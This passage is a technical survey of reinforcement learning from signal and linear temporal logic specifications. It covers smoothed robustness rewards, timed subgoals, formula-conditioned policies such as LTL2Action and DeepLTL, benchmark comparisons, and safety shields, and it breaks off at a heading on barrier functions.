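Robustness is a maximum or minimum over a finished trajectory rather than a sum of rewards for single steps, so the robustness of the whole formula is undefined until the trajectory ends. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) handles unfinished trajectories by adding a third verdict, "unknown", and maximizing a smooth probability that the verdict is "true".

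The policy also needs to know more than its present position, as the robot's return trip under a deadline showed. Aksaray and colleagues handle both problems for formulas of the form F_[0,T] φ or G_[0,T] φ. They first work out how far ahead φ looks, which is its horizon h. They then replace each state of the MDP by a window of the last τ states, where τ is h divided by the length of a time step, rounded up, plus 1. Each window is long enough to compute the robustness r of φ, so the agent can receive a reward at every step. For F the reward is e^(βr), and for G it is −e^(−βr), with a positive constant β. The exponentials make a sum behave like a maximum, because

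max(r₁, …, rₙ) ≤ (1/β) log(e^(βr₁) + … + e^(βrₙ)) ≤ max(r₁, …, rₙ) + (log n)/β.

In the robot's formula, the part inside the outer F spans three seconds, so with one sample per second the window holds four positions. If the robot had 13 possible positions and no speed limit, there would be 13⁴ = 28,561 windows. Speed limits reduce this number. In the grid with two regions, the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, so its 16 states became 676 windows of three states instead of 4,096. The number still grows exponentially with window length, and sampling twice as often almost doubles that length. Later researchers replaced the windows with flags that record which subformulas the trajectory has satisfied, or with automata for STL.

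The exponential rewards also cause problems. With β = 50, which Aksaray and colleagues used, a robustness of 1.5 earns a reward of about 4 × 10³², and they acknowledge that a larger β slows learning. In their proof that the learned policy is nearly optimal, they also treat maximizing the expected sum of exponentials as equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of that sum, which is true only if each policy has a single outcome. For example, one policy for an "eventually" task might always achieve robustness 0.5, while another achieves 1 half the time and −1 otherwise. The first has the higher expected robustness, 0.5 against 0, but the exponential reward favours the second because e⁵⁰ is so much larger than e²⁵.

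### Smoothing, false alarms and false passes

If a designer has a differentiable model of the robot, training can skip trial and error and adjust the policy's weights along the gradient of robustness. The exact minimum gives a poor gradient. In the table, a small change to any position other than the one at second 2 leaves the score at 0.5, so the gradient with respect to the other five positions is zero.

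The usual remedy is the same log-sum-exp function, with β now acting as a sharpness setting:

smooth max(z₁, …, zₘ) = (1/β) log Σ e^(βzᵢ), and smooth min(z₁, …, zₘ) = −(1/β) log Σ e^(−βzᵢ).

Suppose the right-hand margin is 0.5 and the left-hand margin is 0.6. The exact minimum then depends only on the right-hand margin. At β = 10, the smooth minimum gives the right-hand margin a weight of 0.73 and the left-hand margin a weight of 0.27, so improving either one raises the score.

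Smoothing introduces an error of up to (log m)/β for m values, which can change the sign of the score. At β = 10, the smooth minimum of three margins of 0.1 is about −0.01, a false alarm because all three requirements hold. The smooth maximum of two margins of −0.05 is about +0.02, although neither alternative holds. This false pass is more dangerous, since an optimizer that accepts any positive score will accept the violating trajectory. Increasing β to 100 corrects both signs, but the gradient then shifts more abruptly from one sample to another.

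The error can be large when time windows are long. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must stay out of a zone until it has picked up a part. If the arm briefly enters the zone before the pick-up window opens, that intrusion gives every possible pick-up time the same negative score. The smooth maximum of n equal values exceeds them by (log n)/β. With 100 possible pick-up times, β = 10 and exact inner minima, the excess is 0.46, so the overall score is positive for any intrusion less than 0.46 deep.

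Damera and colleagues call a smoothed robustness sound if a non-negative score always means that the trajectory satisfies the formula. Subtracting (log m)/β from the smooth maximum makes log-sum-exp sound, but its gradient then tends to fade on long trajectories. Suppose ten samples violate a requirement, all the others score 0.1 higher, and the designer sets β so that the error never exceeds 0.2. The ten violating samples receive about 51% of the gradient's weight when there are 100 other samples, but 9% when there are 10,000.

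Damera and colleagues avoid this with an operator based on sparsemax, a function that gives most inputs a weight of exactly zero. To compute the smooth minimum, they choose non-negative weights pᵢ that add up to 1 and minimize

Σ pᵢzᵢ + (γ/2) Σ pᵢ²,

then subtract γ/2 from the result. The squared term favours sharing the weight among samples with similar values, and a sample more than γ above the minimum gets none. A matching construction gives the maximum. Both results are at or below the exact value, by less than γ/2 however many samples there are. With γ = 0.2, three margins of 0.1 give a minimum of 0.033, and two margins of −0.05 give a maximum of −0.05, so both signs are now right. False alarms remain possible (three margins of 0.05 give −0.017), but false passes are not, at least at the sampled times. In the example with ten violating samples, those ten receive all the weight at either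 length.

In a simulation of a seven-joint arm next to a person, lengthening the task from 10 to 80 seconds reduced the weight on the violating samples from 0.22 to 0.04 with the sound version of log-sum-exp, while the weight stayed at 1 with sparsemax. In path planning for a wheeled robot, the ordinary log-sum-exp constraint produced a path that violated the formula, while the sparsemax constraint produced one that satisfied it.

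The zero weights also save computation. In *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), the same team planned the motion of two arms that took turns in a shared space. Starting from the previous plan, the sparsemax planner found a new one 6.4 to 27 times faster than the sound log-sum-exp version in a standard optimization package. In closed-loop simulation, both arms met all 54 timed requirements. These experiments optimized trajectories with a known model of the robot, so they don't show how well sparsemax robustness trains a neural policy.

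### Credit for every requirement

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, study the exact minimum from the point of view of a learner that explores by trial and error. If several requirements have equal scores, improving one of them leaves the minimum unchanged, so the learner can't tell that it has made progress. They call this the shadowing problem. An "and" operator A has the shadow-lifting property if, wherever all its inputs equal the same non-zero value, increasing any single input increases the output:

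∂A/∂ρᵢ > 0 at ρ₁ = … = ρ_M = ρ ≠ 0, for every i.

This property conflicts with associativity (grouping doesn't matter) if the operator is also idempotent (combining equal scores returns that score). When A is both, the sets {1, 1, 1 + ε} and {1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε} reduce to {1, 1 + ε} and must receive the same score. A shadow-lifting operator should score the second set higher, because more of its requirements have improved. Log-sum-exp is associative and has the shadow-lifting property, but it isn't idempotent, as the three margins of 0.1 showed.

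Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that no "and" operator can be idempotent, smooth everywhere and sound in the stricter sense that the sign must be right for both satisfying and violating trajectories. If one score is 0 and the other is positive, soundness and continuity force the result to be 0. The operator therefore has zero slope along both axes at the origin. If it is also smooth there, two equal small scores ε give a result much smaller than ε, whereas idempotence requires the result to be ε. The sparsemax operator can be smooth because it is not idempotent and can produce false alarms.

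Their own operator keeps idempotence and strict soundness, and is smooth wherever one requirement is clearly the worst. It takes a weighted average in which scores near the minimum count most, and a parameter ν controls how closely it follows the exact minimum. The operator is not associative, so the reward depends on how the designer groups the requirements in the formula. At ν = 3, the scores 1, 1 and 2 combine to 1.02 if the operator takes them all at once, but to 1.05 if it combines the two 1s first.

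Better behaviour can even lower the reward. If one score stays at −1 while the other rises from −1 to −0.5, the combined score rises from −1 to −0.93, but it falls back to −0.97 when the other score reaches 0. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any operator with all six of their desired properties must reverse direction like this.

They tested the operator on a simulated point robot that had to visit two small circular regions every four seconds. The learning algorithm repeatedly perturbed the robot's controls and moved towards the variations that scored best. In some runs, a feedback controller also guided the robot towards a good solution. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a feasible solution. AG is an earlier measure based on arithmetic and geometric means.

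| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AG | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In successful runs, the new operator satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the exact minimum. But without guidance, the exact minimum succeeded in 21 runs and the new operator in only 15. AG also has the shadow-lifting property but did worst, so that property alone doesn't make a good reward. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AG gives too much reward for large improvements in one requirement, and that its discontinuities disrupt the learning algorithm.

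Which measure works best also depends on the optimizer. In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021) compared six measures on a simulated arm that had to reach three regions at set times. Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator did best with an evolutionary optimizer, while a smooth, sound measure did best with Bayesian optimization.

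### Software that differentiates STL

*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) computes robustness and its gradient for neural-network training faster than their earlier tool, STLCG. STLCG worked backwards through a trajectory one sample at a time. STLCG++ copies the signal into a table with one column per starting time, masks the entries outside the formula's time interval, and takes the maximum or minimum of every column at once. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time by about 95% in one programming library and 85% in another. The "until" operator needs a three-dimensional table, so its memory use grows with the cube of the trajectory's length.

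Masking also avoids an error that arises with exponentially weighted averages, a common alternative to log-sum-exp. These averages aren't associative, so applying them one sample at a time repeatedly softens the earliest values and shrinks their gradients. STLCG++ processes the whole interval in one operation, so every value gets the correct weight.

Kapoor and colleagues blur the edges of the mask so that they can also differentiate with respect to the time limits in the formula. In one experiment, the optimizer adjusted both a path and the period the robot had to spend in a region. The period changed from 14–82% of the run to 37–84%. Adjusting the time limits is useful if the designer is unsure of the right times. It also allows the optimizer to make the task easier, so the objective included a term that favoured longer stays.

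In another experiment, the gradient of robustness guided a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. The samples satisfied one formula 52% of the time and another 62.5% of the time. The gradient pushed samples towards satisfying the formula but did not guarantee that they would.

In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) defined smooth robustness and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the derivative is correct. Isabelle then generated the code, which removes most opportunities for programming errors. GradSTL also accepts samples at irregular times. Between samples, it subtracts the elapsed time from the limits of each interval, so [5, 10] becomes [2.7, 7.7] after 2.3 seconds. They used it to plan a 50-second trip for a medical robot that had to fetch medicine, spend five seconds at the patient's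 bedside and return to its dock without hitting the furniture.

The soundness proof covers only the limit in which the smoothing disappears. GradSTL uses log-sum-exp, so at a smoothing level equivalent to β = 10, two alternatives that each fail by 0.05 combine to about +0.02, which is a false pass. The verified code correctly computes this smoothed value and its derivative.

### Breaking the formula into timed subgoals

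Even an exact, smooth robustness score is available only at the end of a trajectory and may depend on one moment in it. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) argue that the main obstacle is that STL leaves the timing of tasks open. For instance, the formula F_[0,160] A ∧ F_[0,160] B doesn't specify which region to visit first. Choosing times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, turns the task into a list of ordinary goals.

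TGPO makes this choice during training. It first splits the formula into regions to reach at certain times and conditions to maintain over certain intervals. For the robot on a line, it has to pick a time t₁ between 0 and 2 for x ≥ 3, and a time between t₁ and t₁ + 3 for x ≤ −3. If it picks 2 and 5, the policy receives a reward based on x − 3 until second 2 and on −3 − x after that. For the positions in the table these margins are −3, −1, 0.5, −4, −1 and 1, so each step towards the current goal raises the reward. The policy's input includes the time and a record of its progress. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how well each choice of times will work, and TGPO picks the promising ones more often while still trying others at random.

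Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on ten formulas in each of five simulated environments. On a simple point robot, it succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the method of Aksaray and colleagues. The difference was much larger for more complex robots. TGPO succeeded 86.5% of the time with a quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. The other methods also had an advantage in the comparison, since they had ten attempts per starting position and kept the most robust one, while TGPO had a single attempt.

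They then removed parts of the reward in the point-robot environment, leaving the policy's memory intact:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness of the whole formula only | 11.7% |
| Plus a penalty for breaking "always avoid" conditions | 46.9% |
| Plus the penalty and a bonus for each subgoal | 49.8% |
| Plus the penalty and the distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| All of these, with a bonus for completing the task | 89.0% |

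The first row is strong evidence against using the final robustness score as the only reward. It isn't evidence against graded measures in general, because the distance term, which helped most, is itself the robustness of the current subgoal's inequality. That term helped because the policy received it at every step and it measured the subgoal that mattered at the time.

TGPO loses some of the simplicity that made robustness attractive, because the designer again chooses weights by hand, such as 20 for reaching a subgoal. The penalty for unsafe behaviour also varied between environments. The method doesn't cover formulas with "or" or requirements of the form "always eventually". The experiments required choosing at most five points in time.

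### Following a tube

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, settle the timetable before training begins. They use a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, built so that every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. Other algorithms construct the tube. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

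k(r(t) − ‖xₜ − c(t)‖),

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, largest at the centre and negative outside. The policy needs only the current state and the time, with no history or automaton.

A suitable tube for the robot on a line has radius 1 and is centred at 0, 2.25, 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5 at seconds 0 to 5. A robot that stays inside it is at 3.5 or higher at second 2, at −3.5 or lower at second 5, and never more than 5.5 from the origin. With k = 1, the positions in the table earn 1, 0.75, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0, the time determines whether the robot should head right or left, which removes the ambiguity that made memoryless policies fail.

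A tube describes only one way to complete the task. A quicker robot that moves through 0, 3.5, 1, −2, −4 and −4 also satisfies the formula with robustness 0.5, but it spends most of the trip outside the tube and earns −5.25 in total. If a disturbance delays the robot, it still earns more reward for moving back towards the original timetable, even where another route would meet the deadlines.

The guarantee also requires the robot to stay inside the tube at every step, but the learner maximizes a sum of rewards. Suppose the robot follows the centre exactly except at second 2, when it gets only to 2.5. It violates the formula because it never reaches x ≥ 3, yet without discounting it earns 4, more than the 3.25 for the satisfying trajectory in the table. The reward for box-shaped tubes has a similar weakness because it adds up the margins in each dimension, so a large margin in one can outweigh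 a violation in another. If the robot can follow the centre closely, it can avoid both problems. If its motors are too weak for that, the policy with the highest reward may leave the tube at the moment the formula depends on.

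## Giving the network the formula, or letting it learn what to remember

If the robot on a line must instead visit the left side first, the formula changes from F(a ∧ F b) to F(b ∧ F a). Retraining from scratch with the new automaton is wasteful, because the old policy has already learned to reach each side. Retraining a policy that was trained on the robustness of one STL formula is wasteful for the same reason.

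The alternative is to give the policy the formula as a second input and train it on many formulas at once. Formal languages suit this well because a program can generate formulas at random and compute the reward for each. With natural-language commands, someone has to supply a reward function for every command. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) drew training tasks from a family of more than 5 × 10³⁹, so almost every test formula was new to the policy.

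A network can also learn from experience which parts of the past matter, without seeing a formula or an automaton. This avoids building an automaton that may be enormous, but the network still has to be retrained.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

LTL2Action relies on formula progression, an older technique from planning. Progression takes a formula and the label σ of the present step, and returns what the rest of the trajectory still has to satisfy:

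- prog(σ, p) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise.
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ), and prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ).
- prog(σ, Xφ) = φ.
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ).

Since Fφ means "true U φ", the last rule gives prog(σ, Fφ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ Fφ.

The robot's formula, F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬h, stays the same during the first two steps, when no proposition is true. At step 2 the robot is at 3.5 and a is true, so the first part becomes F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b). This simplifies to F b, because any trajectory that satisfies F(a ∧ F b) also satisfies F b. The whole formula is now F b ∧ G ¬h, which records the same progress as the automaton state "a reached". When b becomes true at step 5, only G ¬h is left.

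The formula never becomes simply "true", because the robot could still enter the hazard. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the formula progresses to true and −1 when it progresses to false, so this robot could earn a penalty but never a reward. The designer has to write a task that ends, such as

¬h U (a ∧ (¬h U (b ∧ ¬h))),

which requires the robot to avoid the hazard only until it has finished. A recurrence formula such as GF a never becomes true or false, so the method gives no useful reward for it.

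Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy given the environment's state and the remaining formula needs no other memory. The best such policy achieves the same expected discounted reward as the best policy with access to the whole history.

The policy receives the remaining formula as a vector. To compute this vector, LTL2Action represents the formula as a tree, with each operator above the parts it applies to. A graph neural network gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it from the nodes below, and the top node's vector represents the whole formula. LTL2Action also pretrains this network in an environment with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true, so the network can learn how the operators work before the agent has to move anywhere.

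They tested several versions on a 7 × 7 grid of letters, where the agent had to reach some letters in order while avoiding others. The table gives the average total reward without pretraining. The longer tasks had sequences of up to six letters, compared with three in training, and the wider tasks had three parallel parts instead of two.

| Policy | Tasks like those in training | Longer tasks | Wider tasks |
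|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Next step only | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Progression made the largest difference, and the graph network helped mainly with longer formulas. The policy in the last row receives the propositions that would advance the formula now, but not what comes afterwards. Vaezipoor and colleagues call such policies myopic and show how they fail in an environment with two rooms whose doors lock on entry. Each room has a blue square, but one also has a green square and the other a red one. The task is either "blue, then green" or "blue, then red". A policy that receives only "go to blue" picks the right room half the time.

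### From automaton paths to subgoals

In LTL2Action the network has to learn from rewards what "until" and "eventually" mean. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, leave the temporal operators to an automaton and give the policy a list of subgoals. An earlier method, *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022), already showed the policy its current subgoal together with the ones that follow. DeepLTL extends the idea to tasks without an end. Given a new formula, it works as follows:

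1. It builds an LDBA and searches for every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
2. For each transition on a path, it lists the labels that cause the transition (the "reach" set) and the labels that would take the automaton to some other state (the "avoid" set). Labels that leave the automaton where it is are never in the avoid set, and they are in the reach set only if the path itself stays in that state.
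3. A value network, trained along with the policy, estimates how well the policy would do on each of the resulting sequences, and DeepLTL picks the best.
4. The policy acts with this sequence as an input until the automaton changes state. DeepLTL then chooses again from the new state.

On the robot's line, the possible labels are ∅ (nothing true), {a}, {b}, {a, h} and {b, h}, since any position beyond 6 is also beyond 3. The four-state automaton for F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬h has only one path from "nothing reached" to an accepting cycle, and it gives this sequence:

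| Transition | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| nothing reached → a reached | {a} | {a, h}, {b, h} |
| a reached → done | {b} | {a, h}, {b, h} |
| done → done, repeated forever | ∅, {a}, {b} | {a, h}, {b, h} |

At x = 0 on the way out, the policy's input starts with the first row, so the policy should go right. On the way back, the first row is gone, so the policy should step left from the same position. DeepLTL cuts off the endless last row after a fixed number of visits to the accepting state.

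Training uses random sequences of subgoals rather than formulas. The policy receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence, −1 for meeting a label in the avoid set and 0 otherwise. The first sequences require a single proposition, and longer ones follow once the policy does well. To encode a sequence, the network adds up vectors for the labels in each set, so the order of labels within a set doesn't matter. A recurrent network then processes the subgoals from last to first, because the earliest ones matter most for the next action.

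Some formulas, such as FG a ∨ F b, can be satisfied in more than one way. Here the robot can either reach x ≥ 3 and stay there forever or touch x ≤ −3 once. At x = 2 it is one step from the first region and five from the second, so an accurate value network would assign the first option a higher value. In the LDBA, that option begins with a jump. DeepLTL permits a jump only if the current label wouldn't immediately break the next subgoal, so the robot must reach x ≥ 3 before jumping. This rules out the premature jump from x = 1 that trapped the automaton in its sink.

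In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers between coloured zones whose positions change every episode. On six complex formulas, DeepLTL succeeded 90–98% of the time and LTL2Action 14–93%. GCRL-LTL, which chains together policies trained for single subgoals, succeeded 85–89% of the time but needed 29–73% more steps than DeepLTL. Jackermeier and Abate chose a reward that discounts every step, so DeepLTL can learn a quicker policy over one that succeeds slightly more often.

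Lists of labels become unwieldy when many propositions can be true together. With four propositions, "a and not c" covers four labels, and with twelve it covers 1,024. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) describes StructLTL, which replaces each list with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula. The network then builds the vector for a condition from the vectors of its propositions. In a simulated warehouse, the team trained policies on conditions that joined at most two propositions and tested them on six tasks whose conditions joined three. StructLTL's success rate ranged from 77% to 97%, and DeepLTL's from 4% to 78%.

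### Tests on unseen formulas and harder environments

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on common tasks. It has 19 environment variants based on the letter grid, the coloured zones and a seven-joint robot arm that must reach or avoid coloured regions. Among the methods, RAD-embeddings pretrains a network to encode finite automata, while GenZ-LTL gives the policy only its current subgoal and treats the labels to avoid as a hard constraint. Each method trained for 15 million steps. The table gives success rates on formulas from the training distribution, then on unseen ones.

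| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

On unseen formulas in the zone environment, DeepLTL failed by violating the formula in 13% of runs and by running out of time in another 16%.

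GenZ-LTL's success doesn't refute the argument against myopic policies. The unseen formulas are mostly longer chains of familiar subgoals, and the length of a chain hardly affects a policy that sees one subgoal at a time. Reaching one zone also doesn't make another unreachable in these tasks. Jackermeier and colleagues tested a case where it does, by making all green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. On three tasks where this mattered, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49–65% of the time and StructLTL 92–94%. Each team's tasks favour its own method, since the SpecRLBench team also developed GenZ-LTL. The two results are still compatible, because looking ahead is worth the extra difficulty of learning only if an early choice can spoil a later one.

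DeepLTL had a different weakness on tasks without an end. It violated 21–37% of them in the letter grid and 17–34% in the zones, while GenZ-LTL never violated more than 5% in any environment. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to GenZ-LTL's hard constraint. DeepLTL instead uses a threshold to decide which labels to avoid, and a threshold that works for one formula may be wrong for another.

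The methods generally succeeded less often in harder environments, where a four-legged robot replaced a simple point robot, camera images replaced distance measurements, or the zones moved. When several robots with a joint task used policies trained for one robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded 69–80% of the time and DeepLTL 51–63%. None of these tests introduced new propositions, so a policy that has learned "green" and "blue" still can't follow a formula about "orange".

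### Universal task representations

In LTL2Action, the network that encodes the formula learns only through the policy's errors. While the policy is poor, the encoder gets poor guidance, and unstable encodings make the policy harder to train. LOTUS, which Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) propose in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, trains the encoder directly. It also uses progression and handles only tasks that can be completed in finitely many steps.

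LOTUS treats the encoder as a policy whose action is the vector it outputs. The encoder adds random variation to this vector, and rewards make vectors that led to success more likely. A second training objective places formulas close together if they call for similar behaviour. The distance between two formulas is

d(φ₁, φ₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γW(P₁, P₂),

where r is the expected reward for a formula, P is the probability distribution over the formulas it can progress to, and W measures how far apart two distributions are.

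Zhang and colleagues give three theorems. The first states that a version of this distance is well defined if the policy keeps improving and converges to the optimal one, which is what training is supposed to achieve. The second concerns what happens when formulas within a distance ε of each other share one representation. Let L be the encoder's largest error in reproducing the distance between any two formulas, and let c, between 0 and 1, be the weight on future differences. The best achievable value then changes by at most

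(2ε + 2L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)).

The third theorem gives a similar bound for the reward collected along a trajectory.

These bounds are weak unless the errors are tiny. With γ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and ε = L = 0.01, the second bound allows a change of 0.8, although completing the task may earn only 1. L also covers every pair of formulas, including those absent from the encoder's training, so good results on the training tasks don't show that L is small.

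LOTUS did better than LTL2Action on unseen tasks. On zone tasks with regions to avoid and more parallel parts than in training, LOTUS had an average return of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for LTL2Action. Most of this improvement came from its network design, which scored 0.72 without the new training method.

The same experiments also show how much a method's score can depend on who runs it. On letter tasks with letters to avoid, Zhang and colleagues report an average return of 0.97 for LTL2Action and −0.08 for DeepLTL, even on tasks from the training distribution. SpecRLBench reports the opposite order, with success rates of 59% for LTL2Action and 83% for DeepLTL. The formulas and measures differ, but a reversal this large makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

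### Learning what to remember

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, remove both the formula and the automaton from the policy's input. Their method needs only a program that can check trajectories against the specification. It trains two networks in alternation:

- The predictor takes the history so far and estimates the probability that the current policy will satisfy the specification at a later step. It is a Mamba network, a type of sequence model that updates an internal state at every step.
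- The actor chooses the action from the environment's state and the predictor's features, which are the numbers in the layer just before its final estimate.

If the chance of success depends on how much of the task is done, an accurate predictor has to keep track of progress. Its features can then replace the automaton state.

The proof assumes that the specification corresponds to some deterministic automaton, which the learner never sees, and that reaching an accepting state satisfies the specification. It also needs a distinguishability assumption: the predictor's error is at most ε, and for any two automaton states paired with the same environment state, the true chances of success differ by more than 4ε. Two histories that lead to the same automaton state then get predictions at most 2ε apart, and histories that lead to different states get predictions more than 2ε apart. The prediction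 therefore identifies the automaton state, so some policy that uses only the environment's state and the features does as well as the best policy with full memory.

The robot's original task satisfies the distinguishability assumption at x = 0 if the robot moves at random under a time limit. A robot that has already reached the right side has less left to do than one that hasn't, so it is more likely to finish in time.

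If the task is instead F a ∧ F b, the robot can visit the two sides in either order. Suppose two robots are at x = 0 with the same time left, but one has visited only the right side and the other only the left. If the policy treats left and right alike, their chances of success are equal. The difference is 0, which is not more than 4ε for any positive ε, yet the first robot should go left and the second right. Their features might still differ, since two different vectors can produce the same estimate, but the training objective doesn't require them to. Better training doesn't remove the problem, because both chances are close to 1 once the policy almost always succeeds.

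The assumption also becomes harder to meet as the automaton grows. Chances of success lie between 0 and 1, so if the chances for N automaton states all differ by more than 4ε, ε must be below 1/(4(N − 1)). For 137 states, the predictor's error would have to stay below 0.2 percentage points.

In practice, the features held more information than the proof requires. Brozovich and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the automaton state from the predictor's internal state. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, and 94% of the time on a counting task.

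One of the quadruped tasks was to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, and avoid a red landmark and a second robot. Actor-Predictor reached an average reward of 0.091, against 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, which were both given the automaton's state. It learned more slowly than either because it had neither that state nor rewards for partial progress.

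The counting task required the agent to complete one errand n times and then a second errand n times, with a higher reward for a larger n. CyclER needs a finite automaton, which can't count without limit, so the team built one that counted only to n = 15, which still required 137 states. In 400-step episodes, Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and n = 1 in the fifth. CyclER reached n = 2, and two standard algorithms with Mamba networks but no predictor reached about n = 1.

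It isn't clear how much of this success is due to the predictor. Actor-Predictor also weights trajectories by e^(βR), where R is the reward and β = 10, so rare high counts dominate training. With β = 1, it too stopped at n = 1. The standard algorithms didn't use this weighting, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with it. The choice of sequence model also mattered, since predictors based on a transformer or an LSTM scored 0.2 or less.

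A new specification still requires training. When the team kept a predictor from one quadruped task and trained only a new actor on another, the average reward was 0.098, compared with 0.108 when it trained both from scratch.

### Equivalent formulas, different behaviour

The formulas F a ∧ F b and F b ∧ F a mean the same thing, so a correct automaton accepts the same trajectories for both. LTL2Action's graph network distinguishes the left part of a conjunction from the right, so it can produce different vectors for the two formulas, which can make the policy act differently. LTL2Action simplifies the formula after each step, which removes some of these differences but doesn't reduce all equivalent formulas to one form. The distance in LOTUS is designed to bring equivalent formulas together, but the encoder's error limits how close they get.

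Methods that start from an automaton are less sensitive to how a formula is written. In DeepLTL, the order of the labels in a set makes no difference. StructLTL computes its Boolean conditions from the labels that cause each transition, so two ways of writing the same condition give the same input. For a task that ends, the designer can also reduce the automaton to its smallest deterministic form, which is unique, before extracting the subgoals. Equivalent formulas then give the policy identical inputs, but the automaton may be very large to build. LDBAs for tasks without an end have no unique smallest form, so two equivalent formulas can still lead to different lists of subgoals.

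Identical inputs make the behaviour consistent, but not necessarily correct. In DeepLTL, the automaton runs alongside the policy and registers a step into the hazard, but it doesn't stop the policy from taking that step.

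## Enforcing or checking the formula outside the learner

A penalty discourages forbidden steps but doesn't prevent them. DeepLTL trained its policy with such a penalty, but the policy still entered forbidden zones in some test runs. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimizing a reward gives no formal guarantee for the resulting controller. Some researchers therefore use a separate program, outside the learner, for requirements that must hold. The program either enforces them while the robot runs or tries to prove after training that the policy meets them.

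With this division of labour, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well training went or on what the network's weights mean. A run-time filter also protects the robot during training, when the policy may be close to random. The reward can cover what is hard to write as a formula. For a self-driving car, the formula might require stopping at red lights, while the reward encourages a smooth ride.

### Shields

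A shield is a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one in four steps:

1. **Abstract the system.** The designer writes a finite model of the environment. The model may include behaviour that never occurs, but it must not omit any real behaviour that matters for safety.
2. **Set up a safety game.** The model and an automaton for the safety formula run together. At each step, an "environment" player picks any observation the model allows, and a "system" player responds with an action. The system loses if the trajectory ever violates the formula.
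3. **Find the winning region.** An algorithm removes the states that violate the formula, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state at the next step. It repeats this until nothing changes. The system can stay safe forever from any state that remains.
4. **Override.** At run time, the shield replaces any action that could leave the winning region.

Suppose the robot on a line has momentum. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 and then moves by its new speed. At x = 6 with speed 2 to the right, even braking takes it to 7, so the algorithm removes this state. At x = 4 with speed 3, braking leads to x = 6 with speed 2, so the next round removes this state too. The shield therefore stops the robot from speeding up at x = 1 with speed 2, although the next position would be 4, well short of the hazard.

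Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield for a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game behind this shield has 602 states. The shield needs no information about the learner's objective, which is to save energy.

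A shield can list the permitted actions before the policy chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. As *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) explains, both versions come from the same most permissive winning strategy. If the shield replaces an action, the designer must decide whether to penalize the learner for proposing it or give the ordinary reward. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals, while the ordinary reward gives the learner no reason to avoid them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

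Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the system safe in any environment that fits the model, and that it blocks an action only if some such environment could then cause a violation. If the real environment does something the model rules out, this counts as a win for the system in the game, and the shield provides no guarantees from then on.

### Barrier functions

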